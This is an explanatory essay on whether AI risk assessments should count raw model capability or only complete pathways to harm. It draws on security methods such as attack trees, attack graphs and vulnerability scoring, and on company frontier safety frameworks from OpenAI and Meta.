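# Complete pathways or raw capability: what AI risk assessments should count

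## Capability, pathway and harm: the question and its terms

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI model could cause, or help someone cause, and how likely that harm is. Developers assess their models before release, and government institutes and outside evaluators run their own checks. Much of the evidence comes from tests. Evaluators pick a field where misuse could be serious, often biology, chemistry or computer security, give the model questions or tasks from that field, and compare its results with those of human experts. Models now beat the experts on some of these tests, and it is not obvious how assessors should treat those results.

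The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models on its own private biology and chemistry question sets, which cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates or comparable professional experience score 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The Institute reports that leading models have far surpassed the experts in biology and that their performance in chemistry is catching up fast. These results are part of a wider review of two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, also puts models above PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse.

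Somebody with bad intentions who has such a model still needs money, materials, access to equipment and skill that comes only with practice to cause harm. The Institute itself says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient". The question is whether the score belongs in the risk assessment.

The disagreement over what AI risk assessments should count is partly about facts and partly about words. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk", which gave up after four years and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it. Kaplan half-jokingly proposed a theorem that 50% of the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings. The terms in this dispute are worth defining for the same reason.

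### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently it performs them, "in specific conditions". *Raw capability* means what a model can do under the conditions of a test, regardless of what else an attacker would need to cause harm. It is a property of the model combined with any tools and prompts the evaluators gave it, and it involves no attacker or victim.

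A *pathway* is the sequence of steps that leads from a capability or an intention to a stated harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft voluntary guidelines for developers, notes that harms to public safety often require a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Other tasks may require physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Computer security uses a similar idea, the attack graph, which maps the branching steps an attacker could take through a system.

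People sometimes use "threat model" to mean a pathway, but a threat model is broader. It describes who might cause which harm, by what means and against what defences, and the pathway is only the means. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) prefers to speak of pathways because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

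A *threat actor* is a person, group or state, with specified skills and resources, that might try to cause the harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to draw up separate profiles when different actors could use the same capability differently, such as a criminal organisation and a state that both automate the search for software flaws.

A *complete pathway* is one in which a stated actor could carry out every step with the means available. Whether a pathway is complete therefore depends on the actor and the time. The same list of steps can be complete for a state laboratory but not for a student. A complete pathway is not necessarily a likely one, because an actor who could take every step may not want to, or may try and fail.

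A *bottleneck* is a step that limits the whole pathway because it is costly, rare or likely to fail. Suppose a harm takes four steps, and an actor has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three on reaching it, but only a 1% chance of completing the fourth. The chance of completing all four is about 0.7%. A model that makes the first three steps certain raises this to 1%. A model that only raises the chance at the fourth step to 10% brings the total to about 7%, even though the first model might well score higher on tests.

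*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the comparison tools, usually the internet. An uplift study measures it by giving one group the model and another group only the comparison tools. Uplift therefore describes people working with a model, whereas raw capability describes the model itself. A model may score very well and still provide little uplift, because its users already had good enough sources or cannot make use of its answers. Uplift is much slower to measure than raw capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies with human subjects can take months, while new models arrive from week to week. It proposes forecasting uplift from the cheaper benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast passes a set level. Benchmark scores would then serve as evidence about uplift, not as a substitute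 for it.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. It is easily confused with uplift, which is how much the model improves performance at a task. Because marginal risk concerns harm, it also depends on how many people would attempt the task, what else they would need and who would stop them. Large uplift on a step that was never the bottleneck may add very little risk.

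Measuring marginal risk requires choosing a baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers choose different ones, and a moving baseline can hide a rise in absolute risk. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the previous one, every comparison would show only a small increase, but the total risk would have grown by 63%.

### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers' distinction between hazard and risk covers much of this, and it predates concerns about language models. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) draws the distinction with public controversies over energy production in mind, including those over nuclear reactors. A hazard is simply a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the source causes actual damage. In the paper's example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but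 the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The paper roughly equates risk with hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

To analyse a risk, they said, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

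R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They also took up critics' complaint about a well-known study of reactor safety, that no list of scenarios is ever finished and the dangerous one may be the one nobody thought of. They proposed adding a category for "other" scenarios and asking how much probability the evidence supports giving it.

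An expert-level biology score is not enough to answer any of the three questions. It helps with the first by suggesting scenarios, and it may change the answer to the second. The missing money, materials and skill mostly affect the answer to the second.

Whether the score at least establishes a hazard depends on the definition used. Chin follows international standards in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and treats model capabilities as hazards because the same ability can serve medical research or a weapon. Chin grants that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of the structured arguments that developers make for a system's safety, uses the same definition and observes that the existing literature on such arguments for frontier AI concentrates on capabilities. Bengio and colleagues instead define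 a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. An unused capability hardly fits that definition, though an attacker's use of it would. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the set of triplets without the probabilities, which leaves pairs of scenario and damage. A score alone is not yet a hazard by this definition either, but it becomes part of one when somebody writes down a scenario, however unlikely, in which the capability leads to harm.

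This is Kaplan's theorem at work. Two assessors can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is "hazardous".

### Ladders and gates

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* uses the image of a gate and a ladder to connect most of these terms. Carter Musheno wrote it in August 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The gate is the point beyond which a stated harm becomes feasible for a stated actor. The ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, and its rungs include expertise, money, infrastructure, materials, personnel and access. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to bring about, not how severe it would be.

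Hardly anyone who might cause a harm starts with nothing. A state, a criminal organisation or a trained expert can already complete some of the necessary steps, and AI can help with others by supplying information, writing code, drawing up plans or troubleshooting failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a harm requires ten steps. A novice who can complete two and gets three more from a model is still five short. An organisation that can complete eight may need only two of the same three. The model and its test score are identical in both cases, but the actors' prior abilities differ, so a statement such as "this model is dangerous" is incomplete unless it specifies an actor and a harm.

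A model can help people with one step of a pathway, such as writing a protocol, without measurably helping them complete the whole pathway. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. But a 153-participant trial in a real laboratory found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work.

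The ladder comparison is misleading in one respect. A bottleneck is a rung that others cannot replace, but counting rungs treats them all as equal. An actor who has nine of ten rungs may in practice be no closer to the top than one who has six, if both lack the same essential rung. Musheno's own list of what evaluators should measure allows for this, since it includes which bottleneck the model removes or weakens and which physical constraints and human interventions remain.

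Musheno also proposes that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model only has to weaken the constraint to meet this test, even if the actor still cannot pass the gate, so a capability may count as dangerous before any pathway is complete. Musheno calls a capability *significantly* dangerous if it lets more people achieve the harm or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do it.

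### Recording a capability and acting on it

When a model gets a worrying score on a capability test, an assessor has two decisions to make. The first is whether to record the capability and track it through further testing. The second is whether to take more burdensome measures, such as restricting who may use the model, releasing it in stages or delaying its development. People often argue about "counting" a capability without saying which decision they mean.

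The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance lists measuring misuse risk and mitigating it as separate objectives. It suggests that developers begin with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests and move to more precise ones if the first results are inconclusive or point to a possible risk. It also warns that a concern raised by an inexpensive benchmark may fade under more realistic conditions. A capability can therefore be worth recording even when the evidence for it would not justify holding back a release. Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish between using risk assessment to set priorities among risks and using it to determine whether a risk has crossed a threshold that demands specific action.

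Developers usually link the two decisions with a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls these thresholds the most common way to decide what risk is acceptable in frontier AI. It adds that they mainly capture the possibility of harm, even when developers tie them to general harm scenarios, and often neglect outside factors such as who the likely attackers are.

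In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It described its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the threshold, as a guide for identifying progress in capability and then planning the company's response. OpenAI explained in a further update that a model is critical under the framework if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Both conditions are about what the model can do and don't specify an attacker or a resulting harm. But the second comes close to a complete pathway, because the model would take every step of the attack itself.

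Other triggers depend on steps further down the pathway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a company policy whose threshold is "material uplift" that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is an *outcome-based threshold*, a trigger that depends on how much a model helps an actor carry out a scenario ending in a stated harm. The policy names the harm, but the evaluation marks it down because the company never specified how much uplift is material.

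### Three positions

One view is that a risk assessment should count only complete pathways, so an expert-level score matters only if a stated actor could also carry out every other step. Another is that it should count the capability too, even while steps are missing. A third is that assessors should give every step a probability and let a missing step lower the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this, estimating the risk from attackers who use little or no AI and then, separately, what AI adds. An assessor can hold one of these views about what to record and another about what should trigger safeguards.

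## How computer security judges whether a weakness can be reached

Computer security offers a practical example of the view that only complete pathways count. Organisations run software with more known flaws than they can fix. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, cites a monthly repair rate of 16% for companies. Every patch needs testing, and some repairs must be done by hand. One common way to choose which flaws can wait is by reachability, meaning whether an attacker could get to the flaw from their starting point.

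### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways to achieve one hostile goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the goal at the root and divides it into subgoals until each leaf is a single action. An attacker needs to achieve only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of the branches below an AND node. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. An attacker can cut it open or learn the combination, among other options (OR), but overhearing the combination requires the attacker to listen in and the owner to say it aloud (AND).

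The analyst marks each leaf of the attack tree as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In the terms of the AI dispute, a complete pathway exists when the root is possible for a stated attacker. A missing step therefore rules out the goal only if every route to it needs that step.

An analyst can replace the two labels with numbers, such as the cost of each leaf. An AND node then costs the sum of its children, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child. In one of Schneier's invented examples, the cheapest route into the safe costs $20,000. A countermeasure raises the cost of that route to $80,000, so the attacker switches to another that costs $60,000. An analyst who finds a bottleneck on one branch therefore has to check the neighbouring branches too.

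The answer also depends on who is attacking. Schneier notes that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, whereas bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery. He also found that people tend to worry about the wrong part of the tree. Users of a well-known email encryption program argued over the length of its keys, although an attacker had many easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption. This is an early argument for looking at pathways, since the most technically impressive step may have little effect on whether an attack succeeds.

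Attack trees probably began in government. *Attack Tree Origins*, a history on the website of the attack-tree software vendor Amenaza, points to a paper that Schneier wrote with two employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a co-author from the defence research agency DARPA. The paper drew on a working group that the NSA had sponsored. The patent that Schneier filed on the method in December 1996 lists feasibility, cost, time and probability among the values a node can take. Two of the three positions on AI risk thus amount to filling in the same tree with different values, either whether each step is feasible or how probable it is.

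### Attack graphs and the worst-case assumption

An attack tree works backwards from a goal, while an attack graph can work forwards from the attacker's position to everything within reach. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing reproduce a graph made by a red team (a group that plays the attacker) at Sandia, a US national laboratory, and describe software that generates such graphs automatically.

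*Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a system called NetSPA. Each node in its graph represents the machines the attacker controls so far and the privileges the attacker has on them. Each edge is one action that gains the attacker another machine or more privileges. A path through the graph is a sequence of attacks in which the attacker uses machines captured early on to reach others.

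NetSPA builds the graph mostly from records an organisation already has. A vulnerability scanner examines each section of the network and lists the machines and their known flaws. The system then reduces each flaw to whether an attacker can use it from another machine or only from the same one, and what the attacker gains, which may be an ordinary user's access, an administrator's access, the power to disable a service, or something more limited. NetSPA also reads the firewall's rules to work out which machines can contact which others, and by what kind of connection. Scans alone would miss some of these links, because a firewall may admit traffic only from particular addresses that the scanner doesn't use. Administrators enter the network's overall layout by hand. The system then draws an edge from the attacker's starting point to each flaw within reach, and repeats this from each newly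 captured machine.

The system does not estimate how hard each flaw is to exploit. Lippmann and colleagues had expected to find these details easily, but the public databases were incomplete and inconsistent. They therefore assumed the worst case, that an attacker will exploit any flaw on a machine they can reach in the necessary way. The analysis therefore depends only on the layout of the network, not on the attacker's skill or motives. To support the assumption, they cited a finding that about 70% of the flaws announced in the first half of 2004 were easy to exploit, because exploit code was either available or unnecessary. Exploit code written after an announcement appeared six days later on average.

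To compare repairs, administrators give each machine a value. The system adds up the value of all the machines the attacker can capture and divides by the value of the whole network:

share lost = 100 × (value of captured machines) / (value of all machines)

It then removes the edges that a proposed repair would close and calculates the share again.

Lippmann and colleagues tried NetSPA on three real networks of 200 to 3,400 computers. The scans typically found flaws on hundreds of machines. When NetSPA had the firewall's rules, it usually cut the number people had to examine from many hundreds to fewer than ten. Those checks found wrong firewall rules, servers that needed patches and some false alarms from the scanner. The trials suggest the approach saves a great deal of work, but they don't measure how many real routes the graphs missed, which would matter more to anyone relying on a verdict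 of "unreachable".

### A severe flaw that can wait

An invented network of eleven machines shows how the ranking works. Eight are desktops with no known flaws. Another machine has a severe flaw but no connection to anything. A gateway can be reached from the internet and has a moderate flaw. The last machine is a server that also has a moderate flaw, but only the gateway can contact it. The server is worth 5,000 and each of the other machines is worth 100, values that Lippmann and colleagues also use as examples, so the whole network is worth 6,000.

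| Repair | Machines an outside attacker can still capture | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gateway and server | 85% |
| Isolated machine | Gateway and server | 85% |
| Server | Gateway | 1.7% |
| Gateway | None | 0% |

A defender with time for one repair should fix the moderate flaw on the gateway, because that protects everything from this attacker. Repairing the worst flaw in the building instead would do nothing to stop the attack.

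Suppose the defender fixes only the gateway, and a month later a colleague connects the isolated machine to the internet and lets it contact the server. An attacker can now capture that machine and then the server, and the share lost returns to 85%. The severe flaw moves from the bottom of the list to the top, although the flaw itself hasn't changed. The original ranking was right for the network at the time, but it could only stay right if somebody kept checking the connections.

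### Reachable code

Reachability also matters inside a single program. Most applications include libraries written by other people, and a scanner flags a flawed version of a library even if the application never runs the flawed part. Analysts therefore build a call graph, in which the nodes are functions and the edges are calls from one function to another. If no chain of calls connects any of the application's starting points to the flawed function, the function is unreachable.

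Checking whether a program can reach the flawed code can remove a large share of the alarms. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) applied such a check to 12 popular projects written in the programming language Go. It reduced the number of flaws reported by scanners from 121 to 31, or by 74.4%. The study used Go because its public database records which functions each flaw affects. Most advisories for other languages don't, so people have to identify the affected functions themselves.

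*SCARVA* (2026) describes reachability as necessary for an exploit but not proof of one. Its example is a database program that includes a flawed component and can reach it, but never selects it under the default settings. According to the same paper, an earlier tool called VulTracer removed 94% of one scanner's false alarms by tracing calls, but it did not assess exploitability because proving it across so much software was impractical.

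An "unreachable" verdict can also be wrong, and researchers differ in how much weight they give it. *CAPE* (2026), a tool for ranking flaws, treats a component with no path from an entry point as not exploitable and its alarm as false. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) tests such verdicts by running the programs. Any function that runs despite an "unreachable" verdict counts as an error. The usual test, comparison with a second call graph, is weaker because both graphs can miss the same calls. Running the programs still gives only a minimum number of errors, since test runs don't exercise all the code. The paper's own tool classifies functions as reachable, not reachable or unknown. The third category matters because a missing edge in a call graph may mean either that no call exists or that the analysis failed to find it.

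### Ranking flaws in public

Defenders also rely on public schemes that rank flaws across all software. These schemes start from the CVE list, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score corresponds most closely to Kaplan and Garrick's question about damage. Severity alone doesn't narrow the list of flaws to fix by much, because fixing everything that scores 7 or more would mean fixing over half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

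The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will observe exploitation of a flaw within the next 30 days. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, describes it as a machine-learning model that draws on about 1,400 daily signals. Empirical Security, whose team helped create the system, released version 5 in June 2026 with scores for more than 318,000 flaws. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that, for the same amount of work, using EPSS covered 93% of the risk, while fixing flaws with a CVSS score of at least 9 covered 37%. The institute produced the study with FIRST, which hosts the EPSS working group, so the test was not fully independent. Mell and Spring point out that EPSS leaves out past exploitation by design, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already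 used, and that its underlying data record attempts rather than successful attacks.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers have already used in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. A flaw qualifies only if it has a CVE identifier, matters to US government systems or critical infrastructure, and has an available fix. In December 2024 the catalogue held 1,228 of some 260,000 published flaws, or 0.5%. Flaws can also be added late. In May 2026 CISA (2026) added several with identifiers from 2008 to 2010, on evidence of active exploitation. The entry dates do not show when the first attacks happened, but a defender who waited for a flaw to be listed could have waited a long time.

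Suppliers use a fourth kind of record, the VEX statement, to tell customers whether a flaw affects a product. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) sets out four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. A supplier who answers "not affected" can give one of five reasons, including that the flawed code is absent, that it is not in the execution path, that an adversary cannot control it, or that existing protections deal with it. In an example from CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), a company declares its product unaffected because it removed the flawed code before shipping. CISA describes the justifications as assertions, so a customer who accepts one is relying on the supplier's analysis, but the format at least requires the supplier to state a reason that others can challenge.

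CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order to civilian federal agencies, combines several of these ideas. It sets the deadline for each repair according to whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw on the CVE list, but only the agency can say whether its own machine is exposed. Deadlines run from three to 60 days, or until the next scheduled major upgrade for the least urgent flaws, and taking a machine off the internet can change the deadline, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A flaw on a less exposed machine therefore gets a later deadline, but the agency must still repair it.

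### How few flaws attackers use

Most counts find that attackers have been seen using about 6% of published flaws. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* reports that a July 2024 study by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST counted 13,807 such flaws, about 6% of those published, and that the rate was holding steady. In April 2026, Mertens's *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* gave a range of 5–7%.

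Mell and Spring approached the figure from another direction. They took a flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day window, and combined them into a minimum probability that somebody had ever observed its exploitation:

P(ever) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Small chances add up under this formula. One flaw never scored above 0.16 in any of 20 windows, but its combined probability came to 0.70. The expected share exploited was 1.5% for flaws published since March 2023, 4.7% for those published since February 2022, and 14.6% for the whole list. Attackers have had more time to exploit older flaws, though the older scores are less accurate. The formula also treats the windows as independent, which Mell and Spring list as a possible source of error.

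These percentages don't measure the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw on an exposed machine. The total includes flaws in products that hardly anyone runs, and a flaw counts as exploited after one observed attempt anywhere in the world. The Cyentia Institute found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reached more than a tenth of organisations. Years without an observed attack don't prove a flaw harmless either, since 38% of the exploitation attempts in that study targeted flaws more than ten years old. The 6% figure doesn't make NetSPA's assumption that attackers use every reachable flaw unreasonable, because the two serve different purposes. The assumption tests whether one network would withstand a capable attacker, while the percentage helps defenders decide how to divide limited time among thousands of flaws.

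In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) offer an economic explanation for why so many possible attacks never happen. They observe that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many have weak defences. They argue that a criminal who attacks in bulk must make a profit on average, not just when an attack works. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

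Suppose that one target in a thousand yields $200 and that each attempt costs $1 in effort. The attacker earns an average of 20 cents per attempt, for a net loss of 80 cents, and gives up. If the cost falls to 10 cents, the attacker makes an average profit of 10 cents per attempt, even though no defence has become weaker. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose costs hardly depend on the number of targets, from targeted attacks, which need effort for each one. A tool that automates this effort could make a targeted attack scalable. The low share of exploited flaws therefore reflects what attacks have cost so far, and is weak evidence about what would happen if they became much cheaper.

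Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, also limits the argument to financially motivated crime against internet users at large. He says the traditional requirement to protect against every attack is inappropriate there but remains appropriate in high-assurance settings, where failure is unacceptable. A state or terrorist group that wants one particular outcome doesn't have to profit across a million victims.

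### When "unreachable" is a safe answer

Reachability analysis works best when the defender owns the system and can inspect it. NetSPA required scans of every section of the network and the firewall's actual rules, so administrators had to allow access to both. Lippmann and colleagues had to do the work on site, preferably on a computer without a network connection, because an attacker could also use the attack graph to plan a break-in.

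The map also has to be current. NetSPA's analyses took only a few minutes, so an administrator could repeat them after every change. CISA's directive requires agencies to identify their publicly exposed machines and to confirm their exposed addresses every quarter.

Mistakes must also be repairable. A defender who wrongly lets a flaw wait can usually patch it later, rebuild the machine and look for intruders. CISA (2026) anticipates this need and tells agencies to check, in certain cases, whether an adversary got in before the patch. Some losses are still permanent, because nobody can take back stolen data. But after losing control of one machine, an organisation can usually still correct its map.

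Even under these conditions, the method has known failures. One is that some edges are missing from the map. NetSPA left out physical attacks, the manipulation of staff, attacks that begin when a user contacts a malicious server, and router filtering rules. Schneier admitted that the maker of a tree may forget an attack, and advised passing the tree to other people over several months so they can add what is missing.

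Unknown flaws are harder to deal with, because a scanner finds only what somebody has described. Even publicly disclosed flaws can be missing from the CVE list, and Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 of these on 5 October 2026. The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that the directive's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers use before CISA catalogues them, or those that have no patch. Known flaws can also become more dangerous. Lippmann and colleagues found that many flaws that at first seemed only to let an attacker crash a program later gave full control, once people had developed better exploits.

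Any scheme that scores flaws one at a time misses chains of minor flaws. In the invented network, the gateway and the server each have a moderate flaw, and a scheme that counted only severe flaws would have ignored both. An attack graph is good at finding such chains, but it can find a chain only if the graph includes every link. In one simulation, NetSPA traced how a single flaw in one part of an organisation led to the capture of two other protected parts.

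### When the system is the whole world

NetSPA takes the attacker's ability as given and examines the network's layout. Evaluators who test an AI model's capability do almost the reverse, since they examine the ability. The layout in their case is whatever money, materials, skill and safeguards lie between a user and a harm. An assessor who says that a model's capability is harmless because other steps are missing is making a claim about that layout, and needs the equivalent of the firewall's rules to support it.

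AI risk assessors can map part of the layout that determines whether a weakness can be reached. A company that runs its model on its own servers decides who may use it, what the model will refuse and which conversations to monitor. If the company uses an AI agent on its internal systems, it can inspect the agent's permissions and map what they allow, much as NetSPA maps a network. A hospital can likewise ask whether an attacker with a given model could reach its patient records. The security method transfers fairly well in these cases because the system has an owner and a defined boundary.

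Outside that boundary, nobody knows all the routes and barriers. Suppliers, laboratories, police forces and other governments each see some of the barriers, but none of them can measure a stranger's skills. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it also gives up control over who uses the model and how. An assessor can still ask experts which steps an actor would find difficult, but the experts would be judging from incomplete information, so an honest assessor would rate many routes "unknown".

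The map is also harder to keep current for AI. An administrator can rerun NetSPA in minutes, while large studies of what people can do with an AI model may take months. The model can also change the map, a difficulty with no counterpart in the NetSPA report, since an attacker's skill doesn't alter a firewall's rules. A model that teaches someone a skill they lacked, or speeds up a slow step, adds an edge to the map. If an assessment treats the missing steps as fixed, the release it was meant to inform may therefore make it out of date.

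How much can be repaired depends on both the model and the harm. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Large loss of life is permanent whatever happens to the model. Wrongly judging a weakness unreachable does far more harm in such cases than in an office network, so they are closer to Herley's high-assurance settings than to mass fraud.

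The statistics from computer security don't transfer to AI risk either. The Cyentia Institute's study of exploitation covered more than 8.6 million observations, and forecasters can check EPSS against new attacks every month. Fortunately, there is no comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes. Analogy can't replace those missing cases, so assessors can't use a 6% base rate from computer security to estimate how many dangerous capabilities somebody will turn into harm.

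AI risk assessment can use the same kind of record-keeping as computer security. A federal agency that postpones a repair keeps the flaw on its list and reviews it if the machine's exposure changes. A supplier that declares a product unaffected can give a specific reason, and can answer "under investigation" until it has decided. An AI assessor could likewise record a capability that lacks a complete pathway, name the actor and the missing step, and state which change in the world would reopen the question.

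## The case for counting only complete pathways

An assessor who has recorded a capability and the step it lacks must still decide whether it counts as a risk. On one view, it shouldn't count until a stated actor could take every step. The argument has five premises:

1. A harm needs every step on its pathway.
2. If a model leaves one necessary step out of an actor's reach, it adds no harm by that route.
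3. Assessors have limited attention and developers have limited safeguards, so effort spent on one danger is lost to another.
4. Alarms about capabilities that lead nowhere burden legitimate research and make people slower to believe later warnings.
5. Other people can check a claim about a named pathway more easily than a claim that a model is dangerous in general.

The first premise follows from the definition of a pathway and is the logic of Schneier's AND node. The second is strictly true only if the missing step is impossible. In that case, a model could become perfect at every other step without adding any harm by that route. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether "out of reach" means impossible or only very unlikely.

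### Meta's test for critical risk

The clearest version of this view in company policy is Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), which starts from outcomes instead of capabilities. It lists six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. From each outcome, Meta worked back to "threat scenarios", which describe how a certain kind of actor might use a model, and then to the capabilities the model would need.

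An outcome had to meet four conditions to be on the list. There had to be a causal pathway to it, with at least one scenario along the way that testers could simulate. The harm had to be devastating and large in scale. It had to be new, meaning nobody could already cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools. And its effects had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Tests followed the same order, first checking whether a model had all the capabilities a scenario required. If it did, further tests assessed whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario. Meta defined this as being "an essential controlling factor", which in practice meant that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a model would uniquely enable a scenario and the company couldn't mitigate the risk, the risk was critical and the company had to stop development. If a model gave significant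 uplift towards a scenario without enabling it, the risk was high and the company would not release it. Models that gave less uplift were classed as moderate risk.

The framework therefore took incomplete pathways into account. Partial help was enough to block a release, and only the decision to stop development depended on the stricter test. The company also tracked the relevant capabilities throughout training to decide when to test further.

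Meta described each scenario as an essential part of a longer pathway to catastrophe. If a model seemed to enable one, and so to merit a critical rating, the company would pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and rate the model again, possibly lowering its rating from critical to high. A critic could object that a catastrophe nearly always has one more barrier, so the order to stop might never come. A defender could answer that finding another barrier means the pathway is incomplete, and that a high rating still prevents release.

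Meta said it took this approach to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". It also expected outcomes to stay relevant longer than any list of capabilities. It wanted to concentrate on the most urgent dangers, without spreading its efforts over theoretical ones or unduly hindering harmless models. These reasons are largely the same as the premises about limited attention and false alarms.

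### When two models can do the same thing

Meta argued that if a model can't uniquely enable the essential part of a pathway, nobody can use it to bring about the catastrophe, because that part is "still a barrier". This doesn't follow, because a model may fail to uniquely enable that part either because it can't do it or because something else can do it too, and in the second case the barrier is already gone.

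Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and either model would get an actor through the essential step of a scenario. The scenario would still occur if either model were removed, because the other would be available. Neither model is therefore unique, even though anyone who has one can complete the step. The uniqueness requirement gets harder to meet as more companies catch up. These models might not fall into the high category either, because Meta defined uplift by comparison with a control group that could use existing AI models. If that group had the rival model, the measured uplift might be close to zero.

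The best defence of such comparisons is the marginal-risk argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares the risk from models with published weights to the risk already present from closed models and older technologies such as web search. If a model only duplicates what anyone can get elsewhere, a developer who withholds it gives up its benefits and prevents little harm.

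Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the likely actors, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six were incomplete. They stressed that this didn't make the studies wrong, but it meant the studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society.

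Assessors who use this method can still find considerable risk. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because tools for this had existed for years and defenders used them too. But they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People with little skill could use adapted open models to make such images of specific individuals, and victims had suffered real harm.

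The low cyber rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. Both assumptions needed rechecking as models improved. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, attributed the warning to a belief that powerful offensive capabilities can no longer be restricted to benign users. If that is right, the "uniquely enable" criterion would exclude most of the models that matter in this field, and a finding of low marginal risk could mean only that the risk already existed.

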